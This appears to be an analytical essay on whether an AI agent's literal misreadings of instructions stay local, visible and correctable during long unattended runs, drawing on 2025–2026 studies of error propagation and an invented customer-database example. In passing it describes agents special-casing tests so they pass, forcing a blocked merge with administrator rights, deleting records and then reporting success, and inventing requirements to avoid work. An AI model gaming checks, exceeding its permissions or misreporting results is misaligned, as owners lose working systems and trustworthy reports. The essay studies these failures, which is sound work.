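# Whether literal misreadings stay local and visible in long unattended agent runs

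## The claim that literal errors are easy to catch

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it act through tools, such as a web browser, a command line, a mailbox or a firm's customer database, see the results and choose its next action. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal unsaid, so an agent can follow the wording of an instruction and still do something the person did not mean. One argument for building agents that stick closely to the words is that these errors are easy to spot and fix. That is plausible in a chat window, where a person reads each answer before using it, but less clear for an agent that works through the night with access to live systems.

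### Steps, runs and hours

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company intends its models to behave, describes the basic loop. The model writes a message addressed to a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. A step is one pass through the loop, made up of the model's reasoning, one action and its result. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in a run.

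In an unattended run, no one reviews the agent's actions between the instruction and the end. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on how much agents should do without their users, ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An unattended run is at the far end of that scale or slightly past it, since an observer can at least watch the agent work. The essay also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make the same agent, with the same tools, consult its user before every action or before none. There are good reasons to choose none. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that asking for confirmation at every step would often be impractical, and that too many trivial requests could train users to approve everything automatically.

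The figure people usually cite for how long agents can work alone comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, but it measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The news site The Decoder explained that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Estimates of shorter horizons also have wide margins of error. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, METR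 (2026) gave a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

According to METR, an owner can't use the horizon to decide how long to leave an agent alone. The horizon measures how hard a task is, in human hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that would take a person two working days may be over in a few hours, leaving less time for anyone to step in. A run can also be long without being hard. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of the office work given to agents overnight is a series of short tasks like this.

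METR's tasks are also self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can score. That is sensible for measuring skill, but it means the test designers have tried to remove the ambiguity at issue here. A model near the top of METR's chart could still misread a ten-word request from a busy manager.

### What counts as a literal misreading

A literal misreading fits the words of an instruction but not what its author meant. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives a harmless example. A user asks for "a word that means happy", probably hoping for several to choose from, and gets only one.

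The opposite fault is the inferred-intent error, in which an agent goes beyond the words of a request and guesses wrongly what their author wants. Anthropic's example is a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay and gets back an essay with different content. Both faults are failures to understand the request, not a lack of skill. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise lists misunderstanding the task separately from execution errors, such as giving an incorrect medication dose despite understanding the question.

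OpenAI's own example of misunderstanding shows how hard it can be to separate a literal misreading from a bad guess about what the user wants. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. This looks like a literal misreading, since an empty desktop is a clean one, but it could equally be a bad guess about how thorough the user wanted the assistant to be. A rough test is whether a stranger who had only the sentence could defend the action by pointing at the words, and in this case the stranger just about could.

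Deliberate exploitation of a loophole is the hardest case to separate from literal misreading. Anthropic discusses the request "edit my code so the tests don't fail", which an agent could satisfy by writing code that special-cases the tests so they pass while the program stays broken. This is a literal misreading if the agent took the request at face value, but it is loophole exploitation if the agent's reasoning shows it knew the user wanted working code. The resulting file may be identical in both cases, and the trajectory will not always show which one occurred. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a clearer request helps an agent that misread the first one, whereas an agent that looks for gaps may find another in the new wording.

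### The claim and its advocates

The strongest form of the claim is that a literal agent's behaviour depends on the text of the instruction, so a careful reader can predict it. On this view, when the agent does something unwanted, the owner can trace the error to a particular phrase and fix it by rewording that phrase, much as a programmer fixes a short script by correcting the faulty line. When an agent guesses at intent, there is no such phrase to correct, because part of what drove its action was never in the instruction. Whether such an agent's errors are worse overall is a separate question.

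The whole claim has no obvious defender. The closest argument in a major document is Anthropic's case for clear rules. It writes that rules offer more transparency and predictability up front, "make violations easier to identify", do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Its announcement of the constitution also credits rules with making a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". But it adds that rules can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. Anthropic keeps its firmest rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few high-stakes behaviours, and elsewhere prefers to cultivate judgment.

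Some of these advantages carry over from a company's rules for its model to a user's request. Predictability does, to the extent that the request has only one reading, and so does the ability to trace an error to its wording. But the advantage that matters most for catching errors, that violations of written rules are easy to identify, does not carry over. A checker identifies a violation by comparing the action with the text and finding a mismatch. A literal misreading matches the text, so the checker finds no error.

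### Advice against reading too literally

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to read for meaning, within limits. Anthropic wants requests interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and wants the model to ask the user when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In the Model Spec section "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", OpenAI wants the model to consider underlying intent as well as literal wording, but never to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model may suggest a message to the colleague but may not contact the colleague on its own initiative. A defender of literal agents can therefore cite some of this advice, since both companies worry about overreach as well as pedantry.

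OpenAI advises more caution where actions have consequences. When the user's goals are unclear and the model is acting as an agent, it should limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. If the user seems to have made a slip, such as omitting a "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything that could do serious harm. OpenAI repeated the general approach in March 2026, saying that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes in the August 2026 update of the Model Spec, which concern other matters, such as teenage users and false premises.

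*Preserve Intent Over Literalism*, a page of advice for coding agents on one developer's website, gives the example of an agent told to "merge it", meaning to add a finished change to the main code. The project's required checks have not passed, so the normal merge is blocked. An agent with administrator rights that takes the command literally would use those rights to force the merge. The page advises the agent to leave the block in place, report that the checks are failing and say what has to happen next. It also warns agents not to invent hidden requirements to get out of work.

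The developer's page warns that literal compliance is most dangerous for high-stakes actions. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe, but I think the two are compatible because Anthropic's hard constraints are prohibitions and "merge it" is a command. An agent that rigidly applies a prohibition usually leaves a job unfinished, which the owner finds in the morning, whereas one that rigidly applies a command takes an action, possibly with administrator rights.

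*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes that developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) should aim for a system that follows its users' instructions, since nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough. Under this proposal, whose full name is "do-what-I-mean-and-check", the system reads for intent and then confirms its reading with the person, so the proposal is not a defence of literalism. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, the same writer had become less confident that this would be easy and more confident that developers would try it. In an unattended run, the system can still read for intent, but nobody is there to confirm its reading.

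A sharper version of that complaint appears in *The Genie Problem* (2026), from EHO Musings, a personal newsletter whose author uses coding agents daily. It objects to "unobserved authority", where people give an agent broad powers and then do not watch how it uses them. It argues that precise wording conveys what the user wants and good alignment fills in what the user left out, but that safety also requires someone to observe the agent's reasoning and a system that limits its actions. This is one practitioner's opinion, with no measurements behind it, but it correctly identifies the claim's weakness, which is that it treats precise wording as a substitute for the other parts.

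### Three tests

"Easy to catch" runs together several properties that an error can have separately. It helps to pull them apart.

An error is local if its effects stay in the step, file or record where the agent made it. It is visible if an available observer could notice a sign of it before the harm happens. It is correctable if someone can remove its effects, and not only its cause, with acceptable effort and expense. An error can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a wrong figure may spread through every page of a draft and still be correctable because nobody has sent the draft anywhere, while a mistaken payment may affect only one record and be impossible to recover.

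In ordinary use, a person supplies what each test needs, including the test of locality. When somebody asks a chatbot for a list and gets the wrong one, the error stays in that answer because the person reads it and does not build on it. In an unattended run, nobody reads the list, and the agent's next step starts from it. Some errors would still stay local, for instance because no later step uses the faulty file, but that depends on the task, not on the agent's literalness.

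A literal error is visible only if a person, or at least a program standing in for one, is there to notice it. A log entry may show the error, but if nobody reads it until morning, it comes too late to prevent harm done at 2 a.m. The observer also needs to know what the instruction's author meant, because the agent's action will match the instruction's wording.

The strongest form of the claim is most plainly wrong about correction. Rewording a misread phrase removes the cause of the error and so protects the next run, but it doesn't undo what the current run has already changed. Reversing those changes requires someone to intervene while that is still possible.

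Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar requirement in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, where they consider how to design agents. They list what agents and users need to tell each other before, during and after a run. The agent should say what it is about to do before acting, and afterwards whether it achieved the goal and whether there were side effects. This exchange is partly meant to let users find and correct misconceptions before the agent takes irrevocable actions. They add that the user must be able to verify how the agent understood the goal, because stating it is not enough. In an unattended run, the user states the goal and gets a report at the end, without the exchange in between.

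### An invented example: the customer list

In an invented case, a firm has 9,000 customer records, 400 of them without an email address. In the evening the owner tells an agent, "Remove everyone without an email address, then send the renewal notice to the rest." The owner means to remove them from the mailing list for the notice, but the agent takes the instruction to mean the customer database. The firm keeps a backup.

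| Step | What happens | What a full repair would take from here |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The agent deletes the 400 records | Restore the records from the backup |
| 15 | A sync with the payment system cancels those customers' standing payments, which only they can renew | Restore the records, then get 400 customers to set up their payments again |
| 30 | The agent sends 8,600 renewal notices | The same as after step 15 |
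| 58 | The agent checks for customers without an email address, finds none and reports success | The same as after step 15 |

Much of the claim holds here. The owner can trace the error to the word "remove", because the instruction doesn't specify what to remove people from. A better instruction is easy to write: "Send the renewal notice to every customer with an email address, and do not change any records." With that change, the next run will go fine. The error was a little harder to predict. A careful reader could have listed both readings in advance but could not have known which one the agent would take, because both are literal readings of the sentence.

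The effects of the error were confined to one database until the sync at step 15, and a single restore would have removed them completely. The owner had nine steps in which to notice but was asleep. After the sync, the damage extended to 400 separate payment arrangements that the firm had no power to renew, and the firm cannot email the affected customers to ask them to renew.

The error was visible at step 6, when anyone watching would have seen 400 deletions from the customer database and probably stopped the run. The later signs were less useful, and some were misleading. The 8,600 notices went to exactly the right people, because the mailing is the same on either reading, so an owner who checked the outbox in the morning would have found nothing wrong. The check at step 58 was the most misleading. The agent turned the wording of the instruction into a database query, found no customers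 without an email address, and reported this as success. If it had done what the owner meant, the same query would have found 400, so the zero was the clearest evidence of the error to a reader who knew what the owner had wanted.

An invented case can show how the three properties can occur separately, but not how often they do. Small changes to the case would make the claim hold. If the sync ran once a week, the owner could have restored the records in the morning. If the agent had needed approval for deletions, the error would have ended by step 6. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a rather similar request, from a user who wants an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. It recommends that the agent show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Overnight, a list would have stayed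 unread until someone looked at the screen. Archiving the 400 records would have let the owner restore them, but it would have saved the payments only if the sync treated archived customers differently from deleted ones.

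## How a wrong reading passes from one step to the next

In the customer-list example, the agent at step 6 took "remove" to mean deleting records from the database, and when it checked its own work at step 58, it accepted that reading. It didn't have to misread the sentence a second time, because every step after step 6 worked from a database that no longer contained the 400 customers.

### The plan, the files and the messages

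An agent with a long job often writes a plan first. Suppose the plan here begins, "1. Delete customers with no email address." This line keeps only one of the two possible meanings of the owner's sentence. The agent then works from the plan and has little reason to reread the sentence, because the line looks like a fair paraphrase of it.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs to find the error that caused each failure. They point out that the same wrong commitment can recur in an agent's planning, its actions and its checks of its work, and they group these appearances to avoid counting one error several times. In the customer list example, the error appears in the line in the plan, the deletion and the final check.

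A wrong reading spreads further when the agent saves it in a file. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that builds a table early in a database job and leaves out the filter that excludes deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so the totals are too high even if the agent writes each new query correctly. They call this history error accumulation and classify it as a problem found mainly in long tasks.

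The same study has a separate category for misunderstood instructions, which covers both vague instructions and ones the agent only partly understood. In one example, a user asks an agent to change the permissions on files "except those of mine", and the agent changes them on everything. In another, a user asks to see "churned users", meaning customers who have left, and the agent lists anyone who has not logged in for 30 days, although the organisation defines churn differently. Only the second is a literal misreading, since in the first the agent goes against the words. Wang and colleagues class instruction errors as common to short and long tasks. This fits the mechanism described here, because an agent can misread a one-line job as easily as a long one, but a long job has more steps that can build on the misreading. Their categories overlap, so a single failed run can count as both an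 instruction error and an accumulated error, and we can't tell from the categories alone how often the first grows into the second.

Long runs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. The program running the agent then drops or summarises older messages. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that lost earlier notices about who owned which files. If the owner's original sentence is lost, only the agent's paraphrase remains.

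An agent can also pass on a wrong reading when it hands part of a job to another agent. If the first agent misreads "remove" as "delete", it may tell the second to "delete the 400 customers on this list". The second agent can follow that instruction exactly, and even a cautious one has no ambiguity to ask about, because it never saw the word "remove".

### Why the usual arithmetic does not fit

People often explain the difficulty of long runs with a compounding model. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run, then it completes n steps with probability p^n. If p is 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 0.37.

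Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that success falls to a chosen rate s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate about 693. The model assumes, first, that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and, second, that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues use it only for intuition, and their experiments contradict the first assumption.

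A misreading also breaks the model because the agent decides once what the sentence means and applies that meaning consistently, so its steps are not independent. A better model would include a separate probability, q, of a misreading at the start of the run, making the chance of success (1 − q) × p^n. In a hypothetical 100-step run where q is 10%, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds about 33% of the time, and misreadings figure in roughly 15% of its failures. With 99.99% accuracy, it succeeds about 89% of the time, and misreadings figure in more than nine-tenths of its failures. Better execution therefore makes misreadings a larger share of the remaining failures, unless models also get better at reading instructions.

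In this model, the same instruction is as likely to be misread in a run of ten steps as in a run of 1,000. Longer jobs tend to have longer instructions and more choices to interpret, though, which would raise q. In a longer run, more work depends on the reading. The agent also has more chances to come across something that contradicts its reading, but only evidence from actual runs can show how often agents use those chances to correct it.

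### How mistakes spread in recorded runs

The best evidence on this comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,518 runs. In 565 of them, agents fixed reported problems in real software projects. Another 1,851 were command-line tasks, which the study calls computer use, and the remaining 102 were analyses of biological data. The software and command-line agents ran on models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

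Each step of the software and command-line runs is labeled correct or incorrect. A step counts as incorrect if the agent made a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and it led away from a solution. Two annotators independently identified the first mistake, the earliest incorrect step in a run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement on which step it was had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

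Mistakes clustered heavily. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Wrong steps that occur close together did not necessarily cause one another, because an agent given a task that is too hard for it will make several unrelated mistakes. Rahman and colleagues also had language models read the runs and sort the mistakes into fresh faults and consequences of earlier ones. Fresh faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Part of that fall is automatic, because the first step has no earlier mistakes to follow from, and the two models used as judges agreed only moderately on the sorting (0.64). Still, the two results agree, so a good part of what goes wrong late in a run probably started earlier.

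Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, rose from 24% of first mistakes to 45% of all mistakes. We would expect this pattern if runs often start to go wrong with a false belief or a bad plan, which then leads to bad commands.

It is hard to say how many of those false beliefs were misreadings. The study's list of 88 failure types includes "misread the goal", but the two judges agreed so poorly on individual types (0.30) that its frequency would mean little. Ten of the types never appeared, including guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking about it, and summarising earlier material too crudely. These two were probably absent because of the choice of runs. Benchmark tasks have a fixed way of scoring success, so their designers have reason to remove ambiguity, and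 the software and command-line runs averaged only about 30 steps, which leaves little to summarise. The spread rates therefore describe mistakes in general, most of which were probably technical.

After a first mistake, 30.5% of runs still solved the task. About three-quarters of the runs with a mistake were command-line runs, so this figure mostly reflects them. In 38.5% of cases the agent never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting it.

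In 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed, the annotators found no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually, but some may have another explanation. An agent could misread its task in a defensible way and then work sensibly from that reading, so that every step is correct on the evidence it had but the result is still wrong. The labelling rule would put such a run in the same group. Nobody has separated the two kinds of failure, so this is only a possibility.

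### Short streaks, long consequences

We can use the spread rates to calculate how long a streak of wrong steps lasts. If we model a run as moving between two states, correct and wrong, where the chance of the next state depends only on the current one, and a wrong step follows a wrong step with probability b, then a streak lasts 1/(1 − b) steps on average. The model also predicts the share of all steps that are wrong, which we can check against the true share from the labelled steps.

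| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average streak of wrong steps (calculated) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Share of steps that are wrong (calculated) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps that are wrong (from the labels) | 4.3% | 10.9% |

The model does fairly well on the check and gives very short streaks of wrong steps, with agents returning to correct steps after about two wrong ones on average. Someone could cite these figures to argue that errors stay local.

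But the length of a streak of wrong steps doesn't measure how much a misreading affects the outcome. In the customer list example, an annotator who knew what the owner wanted might label the deletion at step 6 as wrong and the next few dozen steps as correct, since the renewal notices went to the right people. The streak would be one step long, even though the misreading decided the outcome of the whole run. Similarly, in more than 80% of the failed software and command-line runs on record, the final step was labeled "correct".

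Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, adding one number per turn. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model's total is off by 7 at turn 10 and it then adds 90 numbers correctly, it gets 90 correct turns but its final total is still off by 7. A wrong reading can persist in the same way, even if every later step is correct.

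Measuring how long a reading affects a run requires tracing which later steps depend on it. Qi and colleagues did something close to this by hand for 50 failed runs from two earlier benchmarks. The runs contained 381 errors, including one in each run that caused the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the count.

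Even in runs that failed, agents repaired most of their lesser errors, so errors may stay local more often than the compounding model suggests. However, the sample leaves out the errors that mattered most, and an agent can repair an error only if something prompts it to look again.

### Models that copy their own errors

Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely even when no false belief connects them. Sinha and colleagues tested for this in the running-total experiment. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, and at each turn supplied a word whose number the model had to look up and add to the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, answered without writing out its reasoning, it had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

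A model's accuracy might fall over a long session because the text is long or because it contains errors. To separate the two, researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was. They call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a language model tends to produce whatever is most likely to follow the text so far, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

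Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the training rewards success at the task over plausible continuation, and the program removes old reasoning from the history, so the model starts each turn fresh. Shortening the history also helped models that did not reason first. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made errors while rechecking.

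The effect is harder to measure outside the laboratory task. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on these tasks.

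The fix may not work for misreadings. In the running-total task, a model that ignores its past answers and looks up the next word gets the right number, because the dictionary is still available and has only one number for each word. But "Remove everyone without an email address" is ambiguous, so an agent that ignores its past work and rereads the instruction may well interpret it the same way again.

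### Early assumptions in conversation

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) supports that worry. The study split complete instructions from existing benchmarks, such as requests for a database query or a short program, into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so rewording was not the cause of the drop.

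Laban and colleagues trace the loss to the models' assumptions. The models tried to give a full answer before they had the full request, guessed the missing details, and kept relying on those early answers after the user supplied the facts. They mainly became less reliable. Their best attempts at a task got somewhat worse, while the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. With running totals, reasoning before each answer seems to protect a model from its own arithmetic slips, where the right answer is still available, but it did not protect these two models from their early assumptions about what the user wanted. They wrote longer answers on average, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

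Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn recovered some of the lost performance, as did restating the whole request in a final message, but the models still did worse than with a complete instruction. Telling them in advance that the request would arrive in stages improved results by about 1%.

These were short exchanges with a simulated user, not agent runs, and filling a gap in a request is closer to guessing at intent than to reading too literally. But in one respect the test was easier than an unattended run, because the simulated user kept supplying facts that contradicted the early assumption, and an agent working overnight gets no such messages. Even with those facts, the models kept relying on the assumption. Laban and colleagues recommend that users start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message, but someone must first notice that the old conversation went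 wrong.

### Results from newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the best available. The strongest models in the conversation study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Models were already improving fast at simple execution in 2025. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do reliably in a single turn, and found 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents have become better at long tasks since then, so the per-step error rates above probably overstate those of current agents on the same work.

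There is less reason to assume that wrong readings have become easier to correct. The newest models in Rahman and colleagues' data, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear only in the biology runs. Agents in those runs tended neither to notice nor to fix their mistakes, and only 4% of the successful runs contained a mistake. With 102 runs spread over eight models, this is only weak evidence.

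### What tests and error messages can correct

The best evidence for containment is that software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with only 19% for command-line agents. Better noticing does not explain the difference, because the software engineering agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, whereas command-line agents usually noticed it.

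Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed it, while command-line agents recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of agent to feedback. In a software project, the agent can learn from a failing test or an error report that something is wrong, and can confirm the repair with a passing test. A command-line agent may know that something is wrong but have no reliable way to tell whether its next attempt has worked.

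The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the researchers did not give the same agents the same tasks with and without tests, and the two kinds of work differ in other ways. They call the recovery results and the contrasts between domains directional. Even so, a 72% recovery rate with no person involved is high, and it counts against the idea that any early error in an unattended run is bound to spread. A firm whose agents work on well-tested software has some reason to expect many mistakes to stay contained overnight.

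Whether this helps with a misreading depends on what the tests check, because a test compares a result with an expectation someone wrote earlier. If the firm in the customer-list example had a test that failed whenever the number of customer records dropped by more than a few in one night, the deletion at step 6 would have triggered it, and the agent could have restored the records before the sync. Without such a test, the agent sees a database message that 400 rows were deleted, which looks like success to the agent.

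An agent's own tests are a weaker safeguard, because the agent writes them from its own reading of the task. The check at step 58, for example, would have caught a deletion that missed some records, but it could not catch one that the owner never wanted.

Some evidence suggests that the errors left after this sort of feedback are misunderstandings of the task. Qi and colleagues had annotators classify the error responsible for each failure in two sets of failed runs. In the longer software runs, which averaged about 120 steps, 73.4% of these errors conflicted with the task instruction rather than with something the agent had learned during the run. In runs modelled on customer service, the share was 52.4%. Both sets contain only failures, so they can't show how often feedback helped an agent recover from a similar error. A literal misreading also wouldn't count as a conflict of this kind,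 because it agrees with the instruction.

A misreading that breaks nothing may still leave clues. Before deleting the 400 customers, the agent in the example could have seen that they had standing payments, which people rarely set up with a firm that wants to be rid of them. No error would have alerted the agent to this, so it would have had to question the deletion unprompted. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake about one time in seven. That figure includes mistakes that rereading the task description would have exposed.

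## How long a wrong reading stays hidden during the run

An error that breaks nothing at first may still show up later, when a command fails or a file turns out to be missing. If the owner is asleep, much of the damage depends on how many steps the agent takes before then. In the customer-list example, an error message at step 8 could have led to a single restore from the backup, but one at step 16, just after the sync, would have come too late.

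Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured this delay in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Agents are graded only on whether the machine's final state passes a set of tests. Seven models attempted the tasks, each in three agent programs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run in full and decided every label. They agreed closely on the timing (a weighted kappa of at least 0.94).

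All seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the step numbers describe older agents. The researchers gathered the runs from May 2025 onward and took about 71% of them from a published collection. They left out runs that crashed or timed out, which may remove some of the longest failures.

### Three times in a failed run

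The annotators marked up to three steps in each run. The decisive error is the one they judged, with hindsight, to have settled the failure, and it need not be the first thing that went wrong. Lock-in is the step after which they saw no recovery, though recovery may still have been possible. The first observable sign is the first visible evidence of trouble, such as an error message or a failed check. It can come before or after lock-in, and some runs have no such sign.

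The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12 and the median first sign at about step 16. Half of the failed runs lasted 27 steps or fewer.

The median recovery window, counted in each run from the decisive error to lock-in, was only one step, although the median decisive error (step 7) and the median lock-in (step 12) are five steps apart. The two figures can differ because the run with the median error step is often not the run with the median lock-in step. Three invented runs show how this happens.

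| | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Step 2 | Step 12 | 10 steps |
| Run B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| Run C | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The median decisive error comes from run B and the median lock-in from run A. These medians are five steps apart, but no single run had a five-step window between its decisive error and its lock-in.

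The number of steps left for recovery after the decisive error varied widely. It was zero in 39.1% of the failed runs, three or more in 43.9%, and more than ten in 239 runs (about a fifth). A person watching every step would have had time to intervene in many of these runs, but in others they would have had to stop the decisive step itself.

The median first sign covers only the runs that had a sign, so steps 12 and 16 describe different groups of runs. Including the runs in which no sign ever came would make the median later. Zhao and colleagues say that signs appear around ten steps after the decisive error, but this is also a difference between two medians.

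### Newer evidence on the timing

No published study appears to have repeated this annotation on the leading models of 2026. Rahman and colleagues took most of their runs from Terminal-Bench and existing collections. The two datasets may overlap, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a newer check in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed attempts to fix software by an agent running on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, restarted the agent many times from points along each run, and counted how often it succeeded. The largest drop in its chances of success came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, which fits the early decisive errors on Terminal-Bench. The point after which its chances stayed low (below 15%, with 95% confidence) came a median of six steps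 later.

The six-step and one-step figures come from studies that used different tasks and measured different things. Lock-in means that a particular run never recovered, whereas restarts show whether the same agent might have recovered on another try. The one-step window may therefore understate how long a failing run is still worth interrupting.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the software. Someone watching only for changed files would have seen nothing wrong by then. Seven of the runs produced no explicit failure signal even after the edits began.

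Failures seem to start even earlier in runs by teams of agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 88 such runs and placed the start of the failure at a median of 18% of the way through. The final wrong answer, or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later, and in one case 126 steps later. This evidence is weaker because the runs came from older systems and a language model labelled them.

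Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They replayed each agent's changes to the database and looked for one that had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 failures contained such a change. In the rest, the agent left the job undone while it was still possible to finish it. A literal misreading can also leave a job unfinished but recoverable. For example, a user who wants several words for "happy" and gets one can ask again after reading the answer.

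### A website in the wrong directory

One of Zhao and colleagues' runs shows how long an error can go without a sign. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the Git program tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this as success, although it was still in the folder where it had started. The search probably found no repository, so the command used the current folder instead, which produces no error. The annotators marked the agent's mistake at this step as the decisive error.

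At step 6 the agent tried to set up a branch, again saw no output, and went on to build the site. The annotators placed lock-in at this step because the agent never revisited its assumption about where it was. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote the website's pages in the wrong folder and got no error messages. At step 23 it tried to prepare the finished files for saving in Git and got an error that the folder was not a repository. This first sign of the mistake came 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 steps after lock-in.

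A person reading steps 7 to 22 would have seen an agent writing web pages, which is what the task asked for. They would have found the error only by checking where the pages were being saved. The agent could have checked this at any time with `pwd`, a command that prints the current folder. An agent that misreads "remove" has no equivalent command, because what the owner meant is not stored on the machine.

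Other errors stay hidden because the agent is waiting for something that will never happen. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting produces no error message, so nothing prompted the agent to check whom it had asked.

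### Failures that only the requirements expose

In the customer-list example, the decisive error is the deletion at step 6. Lock-in is harder to place. If it is judged by the damage, it happens at the sync in step 15, for a window of nine steps. But annotators who judged by the agent's behaviour, as they seem to have done with the website, might place it soon after step 6, because the agent never reconsiders. Step 15 is the more useful marker for the owner.

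This run never shows an observable sign. No command fails, and the check at step 58 finds the zero the agent expects. The study's median of step 16 would exclude this run.

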